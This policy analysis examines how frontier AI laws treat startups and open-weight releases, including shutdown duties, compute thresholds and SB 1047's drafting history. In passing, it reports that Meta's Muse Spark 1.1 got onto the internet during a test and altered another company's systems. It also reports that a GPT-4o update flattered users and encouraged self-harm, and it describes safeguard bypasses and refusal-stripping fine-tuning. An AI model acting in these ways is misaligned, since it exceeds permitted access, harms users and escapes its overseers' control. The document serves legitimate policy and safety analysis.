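# Startups and Open-Source Developers under Frontier AI Safety Laws, and Shutdown Duties for Openly Released Models

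## Frontier AI laws, small developers and published weights

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, the European Union regulates these models in its AI Act, and the US Congress had several bills before it in 2026. The American laws address catastrophic risk, which usually means dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, for example after someone uses a model to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

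Startups and open-source developers object to frontier AI laws for different reasons, so a clause that addresses one group's objection may not address the other's. Startups say that the duties cost too much and apply to companies that are too small. Open-source developers say that some duties, especially a duty to be able to shut a model down, cannot be met once other people have copied the model.

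### Weights, hosting and downloading

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it. The developer sets the weights through training, in which the model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. The result is a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

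People who download a model's weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and the result is a derivative model. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own production records, while someone else might use the same method to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons.

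A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and users send it questions over the internet without receiving the weights. The developer can close a user's account, alter the model or withdraw it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and their release cannot be undone (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, went from a hosted service to published weights within days. Moonshot launched it in July 2026 on its own website and programming interface, and promised in the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), to release the weights by July 27. Three days after the launch, the company stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). By July 27, seven providers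 were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Once the weights were released, Moonshot could no longer stop K3 by turning off its own service.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open-source"

An open-source software licence lets anyone use, study, change and share a program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has extended it to AI, where it also requires information about the training data. Hardly any well-known model meets that definition. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about training data. The report also describes a more complete release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

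Licences can also fall short of open source. K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot for writing "open weight" and never "open source" in its own materials. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses the terms more loosely, applying "open-source" to the Kimi models and explaining that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights.

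The distinction between "open-weight" and "open-source" matters because a legal exemption for open-source models may not cover a model with a licence like K3's. An open-source model is an open-weight model whose licence lets people freely use, study, change and share it, and each law adds its own conditions.

### What a frontier law can require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. Under all nine, developers must write a safety plan, publish it (usually with commercial secrets removed), assess what dangerous things the model can do, and take measures against those risks. Nearly all also require developers to secure the weights against theft. Many require them to report serious incidents, typically within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is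 in imminent danger. Outside audits are more contested, and legislators in California and New York removed audit requirements from bills that later passed.

Two other kinds of duty, shutdown and liability, burden developers more. A shutdown duty requires the developer to be able to shut down the model and perhaps its derivatives. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained one, but CSIS found none in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Liability makes the developer pay after the fact if its model causes harm or if it failed to take the care the law requires.

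A developer that publishes weights can meet its duties more easily before release than after. Before release, it can write a plan and test the model, as any other developer can, and keep the weights secure. After release, reporting incidents is harder because nobody is obliged to tell the developer what happens on other people's computers, and the developer can't carry out a shutdown duty on copies it doesn't control. Liability also raises a question of fairness, because the harm may come from a version that somebody else altered.

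### How a law can spare small developers

Most frontier laws begin with computing power. They count the arithmetic operations used in training, each of which is one FLOP, and cover only models above a set total. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip, which is something else.) A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each token: two to make a prediction and four to learn from it. Many recent models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and then only the active ones count. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of initial training, so the sum is

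6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is much of the appeal of a compute threshold. The weakness is that operations keep getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in AI* that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If the whole cost of training followed that trend, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $67 million next year, and smaller and smaller companies could afford the same number of operations.

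Lawmakers can therefore add a test of training cost, as SB 1047 did with a figure of $100 million. But the cost of one run is a poor measure of the size of the company behind it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that developers spend most of their research computing on experiments and other work besides the final run. DeepSeek's R1 model had a reported cost of only $6 million, but CSIS judges that the work leading to it cost much more in total. To address this, a Michigan bill would also count what the developer spent on models over the previous twelve months.

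The remaining measure is annual revenue. The American state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million a year. A startup with few customers is therefore exempt from those duties, even if it has raised enough money from investors to train a very large model. Whether this is a flaw depends on the law's purpose, because a revenue test measures whether a developer can afford to comply, not how dangerous its model is.

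### Three groups that the debate merges

The terms "small developers" and "open source" cover at least three groups, but critics of these laws often use them together as if they meant the same people.

Some startups, such as Moonshot, train large models of their own and may cross a compute threshold. Their concern is the direct cost of compliance, so a revenue or spending test helps them most. Publishing their weights doesn't change that cost unless the law exempts open models.

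Many more startups build on a model that somebody else trained. They rarely come near a compute threshold, and their main concern is an indirect effect: a law could make publishing weights so risky that developers stop releasing free models. They also need to know when fine-tuning makes them a regulated developer. This question can arise in practice because a company that adapts a model may do most of the training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built its Composer models on Moonshot's K2.5, with about a quarter of the total compute going into the base model and three quarters into Cursor's own training.

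Some large companies also publish weights, including Alibaba, Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Thresholds meant for small firms will not exempt them, and should not. These companies gain from exemptions for open models and lose most from shutdown duties and from liability for other people's versions of their models. A startup that builds on their models has good reason to side with them, but a rule that burdens Meta does not necessarily burden startups in the same way.

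### Who publishes the leading models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), summarises a study by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which hosts more than three million of them. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models take most of the places among the most popular, and developers have built over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Z.ai also publishes strong open-weight models, the GLM series. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily describes as the world's largest open model by parameter count.

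How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on the test. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The difference in score was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A measurement from October 2025 showed a lag of about three months. Hugging Face estimates two to five months.

Other tests show a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, probably because developers, knowingly or not, train their models on material close to the public questions. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind in April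 2026. The article took Kimi K3 as a sign that this lead had collapsed, but that went too far, because closed models held the first four places and open ones the next four in Mozilla's snapshot of a leading index on September 1.

Cyberattacks matter most here, since every American bill in the CSIS comparison covers them. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, whereas earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on these tasks when it was released, but still well below the strongest closed American systems. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3. Even so, GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers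 had published but not yet shipped to users.

If this pattern holds, a capability that alarms legislators in a hosted model will appear in a downloadable model within a year, and probably sooner.

### Training compute and the legal thresholds

The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 training operations and the American state laws at 10^26. Few companies now disclose how much compute they used, so the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The table takes them from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models and the 2026 data behind its capability index.

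| Model | Developer | Access at release | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | hosted | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | hosted | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | hosted | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | open weights | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | open weights | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | open weights | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | open weights | 4.9 × 10^24 |
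| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | open weights | 4.2 × 10^24 |

Some of these numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts its "confident" estimates within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Estimates can also change. Epoch's 2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but by May 2026 CSIS was citing Epoch for three models above 10^26 (GPT-4.5 and the two Grok models). The true number of models above 10^26 in 2026 is probably higher than three, because Epoch's data have no compute figure for most of the year's leading closed models.

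It is clearer which thresholds open-weight models have crossed. Kimi K2.5's estimate is a "likely" one, so the true figure could be as high as 5.8 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26. Kimi K3 is much bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives 104 billion active parameters, and by the rule of six K3 would pass 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion. Kimi K2's initial training used 15.5 trillion tokens, and People's Daily reports 36 trillion for a model built on Qwen. K3 has therefore probably crossed the European threshold and probably not the American one, unless later stages of training added far more compute than usual. K3.1 Pro is larger and may be closer to 10^26.

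The American threshold therefore misses most or all of the open-weight models that people actually download, while the European one covers some of them and not others. A model trained with relatively little compute can still be capable. In Epoch's index, Kimi K2.5 scores level with Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, on little more than a hundredth of the estimated compute. Developers of open models have had to economise. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. But their training runs are growing as well. Training compute at the frontier has increased fivefold each year since 2020, and at that pace a developer at 10^25 operations today would reach 10^26 in about seventeen months.

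## What a developer can still control after publishing a model's weights

Suppose outside testers discover, 30 days after a model's release, that it gives real help with attacks on hospital computer networks. A developer that hosts the model can act on every running copy, but one that has published the weights can act only on its own copy and ask other people to act on theirs.

| Measure | Hosted model | Same model with public weights |
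|---|---|---|
| Stop serving the model | Ends all use, usually within hours | Ends use on the developer's own servers only |
| Patch it | Every user gets the fix at once | Fixes the developer's own service and no other copy |
| Restrict or ban users | Closes the account, though the person may open another | Doesn't affect anyone who runs a copy |
| Monitor use | Can reveal who has already misused the model | Reveals nothing about other people's machines |
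| Withdraw the download | There is no download | Slows new users; existing copies keep working |
| Ask hosting sites and clouds to remove copies | Clouds that resell the model cut off access | Removes the copies that are easiest to find, if the companies agree |
| End the licence | Adds little once access has gone | Where the licence allows it, deters companies that fear a lawsuit |
| Publish a corrected version | Replaces the old version | Users may adopt it or keep the old version |

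### How Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026

Most of the hosted measures came into use during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon took its concerns to the government.

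On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 pm Eastern. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

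The shutdown took less than five hours. At 9:26 pm Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) has a copy of the notice. Willison (2026) published on his blog the log of a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm, and the next attempt failed at 9:59.

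The legal basis was new. The department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect without a public rulemaking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later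 told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

Anthropic got its models back by patching them with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The government had rejected earlier fixes as inadequate, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government allowed Mythos to return for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1.

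The two sides still disagree about whether the shutdown was necessary. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a grave flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. One model it tested, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if the finding is right, the capability that worried the government remained available throughout the shutdown in a model that nobody could switch off. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Members of Congress, 2026), four House members asked the Commerce secretary whether open-weight models with a similar capability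 remained unrestricted.

Because Anthropic hosted Fable, it could also review what users had done. It required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. In the hospital example, such records would go back roughly to the day of release, and the developer could search them for people who had already exploited the hazard.

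A provider's control over a hosted model is a risk for startups that build on it, because their products can stop working overnight in a dispute to which they are not a party. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* cites reports that some developers are moving to open weights because nobody can pressure a provider into switching them off. These developers value the same property that a shutdown duty treats as a defect.

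### The same hazard in a downloaded model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

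Download counts only roughly indicate how many copies of a model exist. They include repeated downloads by automated systems and miss copies shared privately. A developer that wanted to recall a popular model would also have to find its derivatives, since a fine-tuned version may keep the hazard under a different name. The Qwen family alone has over 170,000 derivatives.

If testers found the hospital hazard in gpt-oss, OpenAI could delete the model's page on Hugging Face and ask the site to remove duplicates, which would put off casual users. But Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites already struggle to identify models that break their rules. Researchers have some tools that could help find copies, such as statistical tests of whether one model descends from another and watermarks built into the weights, but these don't stop a copy from running on a private computer.

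OpenAI would have even less control through the licence, because it published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which grants its copyright permissions irrevocably. Other developers reserve more rights in their licences, but these are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used them anyway.

OpenAI could also publish a corrected version. Many users would adopt it, especially companies with security departments, but someone who wanted to attack a hospital would keep the old one. Every measure that relies on users' cooperation likewise works best on the people who were least likely to cause harm.

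A government would also have trouble controlling published weights. The export regulations behind the June order exempt software that has already spread widely, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A January 2025 rule, since rescinded, controlled the weights of some closed models but not published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Even without these exemptions, an order to the developer would bind only one of the thousands of holders of the weights. The EU can order a model recalled, but that order would have the same limit.

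### Stolen weights, other companies' clouds and vetted users

A closed developer can lose control of its model if someone steals the weights, because the thief's copy will still run after the developer shuts down its own service. In some ways this developer is better off than one that published its weights. The thief may keep the weights secret, so there may be few copies, and a hosting site or cloud provider has a clear legal reason to remove stolen files. But neither developer could obey a law that required every copy to stop. The duty to secure weights applies earlier, while the developer can still prevent the theft.

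A developer's control over a model on third-party clouds depends on how the cloud provider got the model. AWS offered Fable under an agreement with Anthropic and cut off its customers' access when Anthropic asked. This arrangement added a step, and when Anthropic restored its own service, it could promise only that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. When a developer publishes the weights, as with Kimi K3, other providers can keep selling access after the developer closes its own service.

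Limiting access to vetted users gives a developer finer control. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos from a global telecom company before the June order, and that the White House said the company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Other customers kept their access. Vetting helped again when the government relaxed its order. The government could name organisations allowed to use Mythos, while Fable, whose users Anthropic could not sort by nationality, stayed offline. A developer loses this control if vetted users can download the weights, because each recipient could leak them. The developer would then depend on contracts and people's honesty.

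### From lost control to a legal duty

Open-source developers argue that a law requiring them to be able to shut down every copy of a model effectively bans the open release of any model it covers, even if the law never mentions open weights. They reason that a developer must control the running copies to stop them, and that publishing the weights permanently ends that control, which makes the duty impossible to meet.

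A developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop every copy, but it can still stop the copies it runs itself, take down its download page and notify the hosting sites. Legislators can limit a shutdown duty to those steps.

The claim that the developer loses control for good is harder to dispute, though people often stretch it to mean that nobody can restrict access. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disagrees, pointing out that most users get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach those companies. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's opposing view that weights spread worldwide within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy is more convincing about very large models, which few people can run on their own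 hardware, than about small ones, and he concedes that services abroad would escape a ban unless governments cooperated. He describes a government's power over intermediaries, which gives the developer no control and so doesn't justify a shutdown duty that falls on the developer.

If a shutdown clause effectively banned publishing a model's weights, the developer could still host the model. The ban would matter little to a company that earns its money from a hosted service, but a great deal to one whose customers want to run models themselves. A legislature might reasonably forbid the open release of a sufficiently dangerous model, but it should debate that ban and state it explicitly, because a ban that results from a shutdown clause may cover models that nobody meant to forbid.

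People who accept the argument disagree about what to do. Some want to exempt open models, either from the shutdown duty or from the whole law. An exemption keeps open release legal, but it would also let a developer escape its duties by publishing the model for which they matter most. MacCarthy makes this complaint about the US government's voluntary review programme, which apparently leaves out open-weight models. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the successor less strictly just because its weights would be public.

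Another answer is to limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, as California's SB 1047 did after amendment. Developers can comply with such a duty, but it achieves little once a model has spread. In the hospital example, the developer would turn off its own service, and everyone with a copy would keep using theirs.

The remaining answer is to require more of developers before release, because release cannot be undone. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access in which a developer may open a model further as it produces evidence of safety. This fits well with a limited shutdown duty, and the combination seems the most sensible response to the argument because it puts the burden on developers while they can still act. But small developers would have to spend time and money before they have any revenue from the model, and the requirements would bind only developers within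 the law's reach. This approach also assumes that testing and safeguards before release can work.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from published weights than from a hosted model. Researchers therefore look for safeguards that an attacker could undo only with a lot of further training. They often measure that training in steps, each one a round of adjustments to the weights.

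The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested what happens if a model never reads about a dangerous subject. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered out text related to biological threats for some of them. A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

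In the strict version, the researchers removed everything the program flagged. In the milder version, they used a classifier to recheck the documents flagged for the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, often fewer.

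This is a large improvement, but from a low starting point. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the tokens used to train the models, so an attacker who went well past the tested limit would still need only a tiny fraction of the original training. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, acknowledge that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be the bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big. The filtered models could also use dangerous information from elsewhere, such as a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood attacks that combined this with further training.

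It is also unclear how well filtering works outside biology. Casper and colleagues judge that it works best when developers can remove a whole field of science or engineering. Cybersecurity is a doubtful candidate because attacking and defending a system require much the same knowledge. A company that filtered its data well enough to prevent the hospital hazard might also make its model useless to the hospital's security staff.

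Two papers from October 2026 reach different conclusions about filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tests the method on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks involving viruses and no worse at others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because *Deep Ignorance* tested only one fairly small size.

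*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether filtering caused the resistance. Its experiments used few resources to reproduce the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by changing the model's parameterisation, the way its numbers are arranged. A model can therefore be slow to retrain even if its training data was never filtered. If this finding holds up, filtering may do little to stop someone from putting the knowledge back, though it still keeps that knowledge out of the model as released.

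Methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model have done worse. They tend to hide the knowledge instead, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which also notes that proposals for mathematically provable limits have not been tested on models of frontier size. For now, no developer could show that it complied with a law requiring safeguards to survive publication.

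### Testing for the worst case and delaying the weights

A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what would happen. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They made private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with existing models, partly because of the "lack of meaningful post-release interventions".

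On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat the company's hosted model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

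The study also found that OpenAI's filtering made no clear difference to gpt-oss's biology scores. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the model's training. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tested a much stronger, nearly complete removal. Together, the results suggest that a developer can't expect credit just for reporting that it filtered its data.

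OpenAI's approach is a reasonable model for a legal test, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment. But OpenAI's result describes what attackers could do with the training methods of August 2025, and the weights will still be around when methods have improved. A comparison with existing open models also becomes easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger one, so a series of releases that each add only a little risk can add a lot in total. Such tests are also expensive for startups, few of which have OpenAI's training tools or specialists. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

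A less demanding option is to host the model for a while, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if nothing serious turns up. In the example at the start of this section, six weeks of hosting would have let the developer patch a problem that instead became irreversible. Hazards do surface on this timescale. Meta disclosed the Muse Spark incident 27 days after opening the model to the public. A hosted period as short as Kimi K3's would end too soon to catch such hazards.

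## California's SB 1047 and open release: the shutdown duty and its amendments

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large AI models to be able to shut them down. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded, and over the next seven months legislators rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" at least three times. Both houses passed the bill in late August, but the governor vetoed it, so no court interpreted the final wording.

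The final bill applied to a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The developer could decide when to order a shutdown, but had to describe the conditions for one in a written safety protocol, publish the protocol with limited redactions, and follow it.

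### How the definition of "full shutdown" changed

The table compares four versions of the bill. The earliest is the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Both June versions appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The last is the version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

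| Version | What a full shutdown stopped | Which copies counted |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced February 7 | The model, "including all copies and derivative models" | Those in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| Amended June 5 | The same | Those held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, except models obtained under a standard licence |
| Committee text, June 18 | "Any of" training, "a covered model" and its derivatives | Derivatives only if "controlled by a developer"; no stated limit for the model itself |
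| Passed August 28–29 | "All of" the same three | Models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

The phrase "a person" made the February wording ambiguous. The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other non-governmental group, so taken literally, a full shutdown covered every privately owned computer with a copy of the model. The more natural reading is that "a person" meant the developer who had the duty, but a company deciding whether to publish weights had little reason to rely on that.

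A developer could avoid the shutdown duty in the February version of the bill by showing that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. This was harder to show because the developer also had to account for anything outside experts could get the model to do through fine-tuning.

By June 5 the definition covered only computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also had an exception for models obtained under a licence that was neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. Most open releases fit this exception, because anyone who accepts the standard terms may download the files. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented the exception as a response to open-source developers' worries.

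The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted objections from the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exception needlessly hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The Chamber had a point about clarity, because the exception depended on how people got access and didn't mention weights. It might even have exempted a hosted chatbot whose users all click through the same terms. The committee replaced the whole definition two weeks later.

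### The dispute over a "kill switch"

The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, made the most direct open-source objection in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which responded to a version of the bill from the spring. It argued that a developer no longer controls a model once somebody else has downloaded it, and that legislators should explain how a shutdown could work for open source before requiring one. No openly available model had reached 10^26 operations at the time, but the Alliance expected that to change and thought the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. It asked legislators to limit developers' obligations to models the developers still control.

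The committee's new definition was supposed to do this. The committee explained in its analysis that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without adding anything to the model itself. It said open-source developers could therefore "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". Wiener made the same argument on July 1 in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had investments in nearly 100 AI companies and had publicly criticised the bill. He wrote that the shutdown requirement "only applies to models within the control of the developer".

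Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted that sentence in its reply of August 2 and called it inaccurate. In the committee's definition, the words "controlled by a developer" followed "all covered model derivatives" but not "a covered model". The firm concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, even one it did not control.

The rest of the bill supports Wiener's reading. Its definition of a derivative included "an unmodified copy of a covered model", so a downloaded copy was a derivative, and a developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled. On this reading, "a covered model" meant the developer's own original. But to rely on it, a company would have needed to notice that the bill counted an exact copy as a derivative, and to trust that a court would read the bill the same way. The shutdown definition was also flawed because it listed three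 things and required a shutdown of "any of" them. The European Audiovisual Observatory accordingly summarised them as alternatives, and a developer might have argued that it complied if it could stop only its training run.

The passed text closed both gaps by requiring developers to be able to stop all three and by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model". The same definition appears in the August 22 version reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), so legislators made the change within three weeks of the firm's letter. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation of the August text, draws the intended conclusion that the shutdown duty doesn't apply to other people's copies of released weights, because those copies are outside the developer's control.

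The bill never defined control. Copies that a developer ran on rented servers were surely within its control, although the final text dropped the February version's express mention of computers "remotely provided by agreement". It is less clear whether a developer controlled copies of its model that a cloud company resold, as Amazon did with Anthropic's Fable. To stop those copies promptly, the developer would have needed a contract that guaranteed the cloud company's help.

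Andreessen Horowitz made two further arguments against the shutdown duty, and neither is strong. It claimed that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer can't know before training whether its model will be covered. But developers plan a run's computing budget in advance, so only those close to the threshold would be in doubt. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, just as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption. That would be a serious objection to putting shutdown code in the weights, but the bill didn't require any, and a developer could comply by being able to turn off its own servers.

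### When a fine-tuned model became someone else's responsibility

The bill also had to specify who is responsible for a model after someone else changes it. The first version exempted derivatives from most of its duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a developer could avoid those duties by copying its own model to different machines and calling the copy an exempt derivative. The committee therefore made developers responsible for both covered models and "covered model derivatives".

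In the final text, this term included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, such as connecting the model to new tools. It also included copies fine-tuned up to a limit. A copy fine-tuned beyond that limit was a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it became its developer.

Legislators repeatedly changed how much fine-tuning a model could undergo and still count as a derivative of the original. The February bill set no limit. The June 5 version set it at a quarter of the computing power used to train the original. The committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the training compute of the smallest covered model but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much. By August, the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million before the model stopped counting as a derivative.

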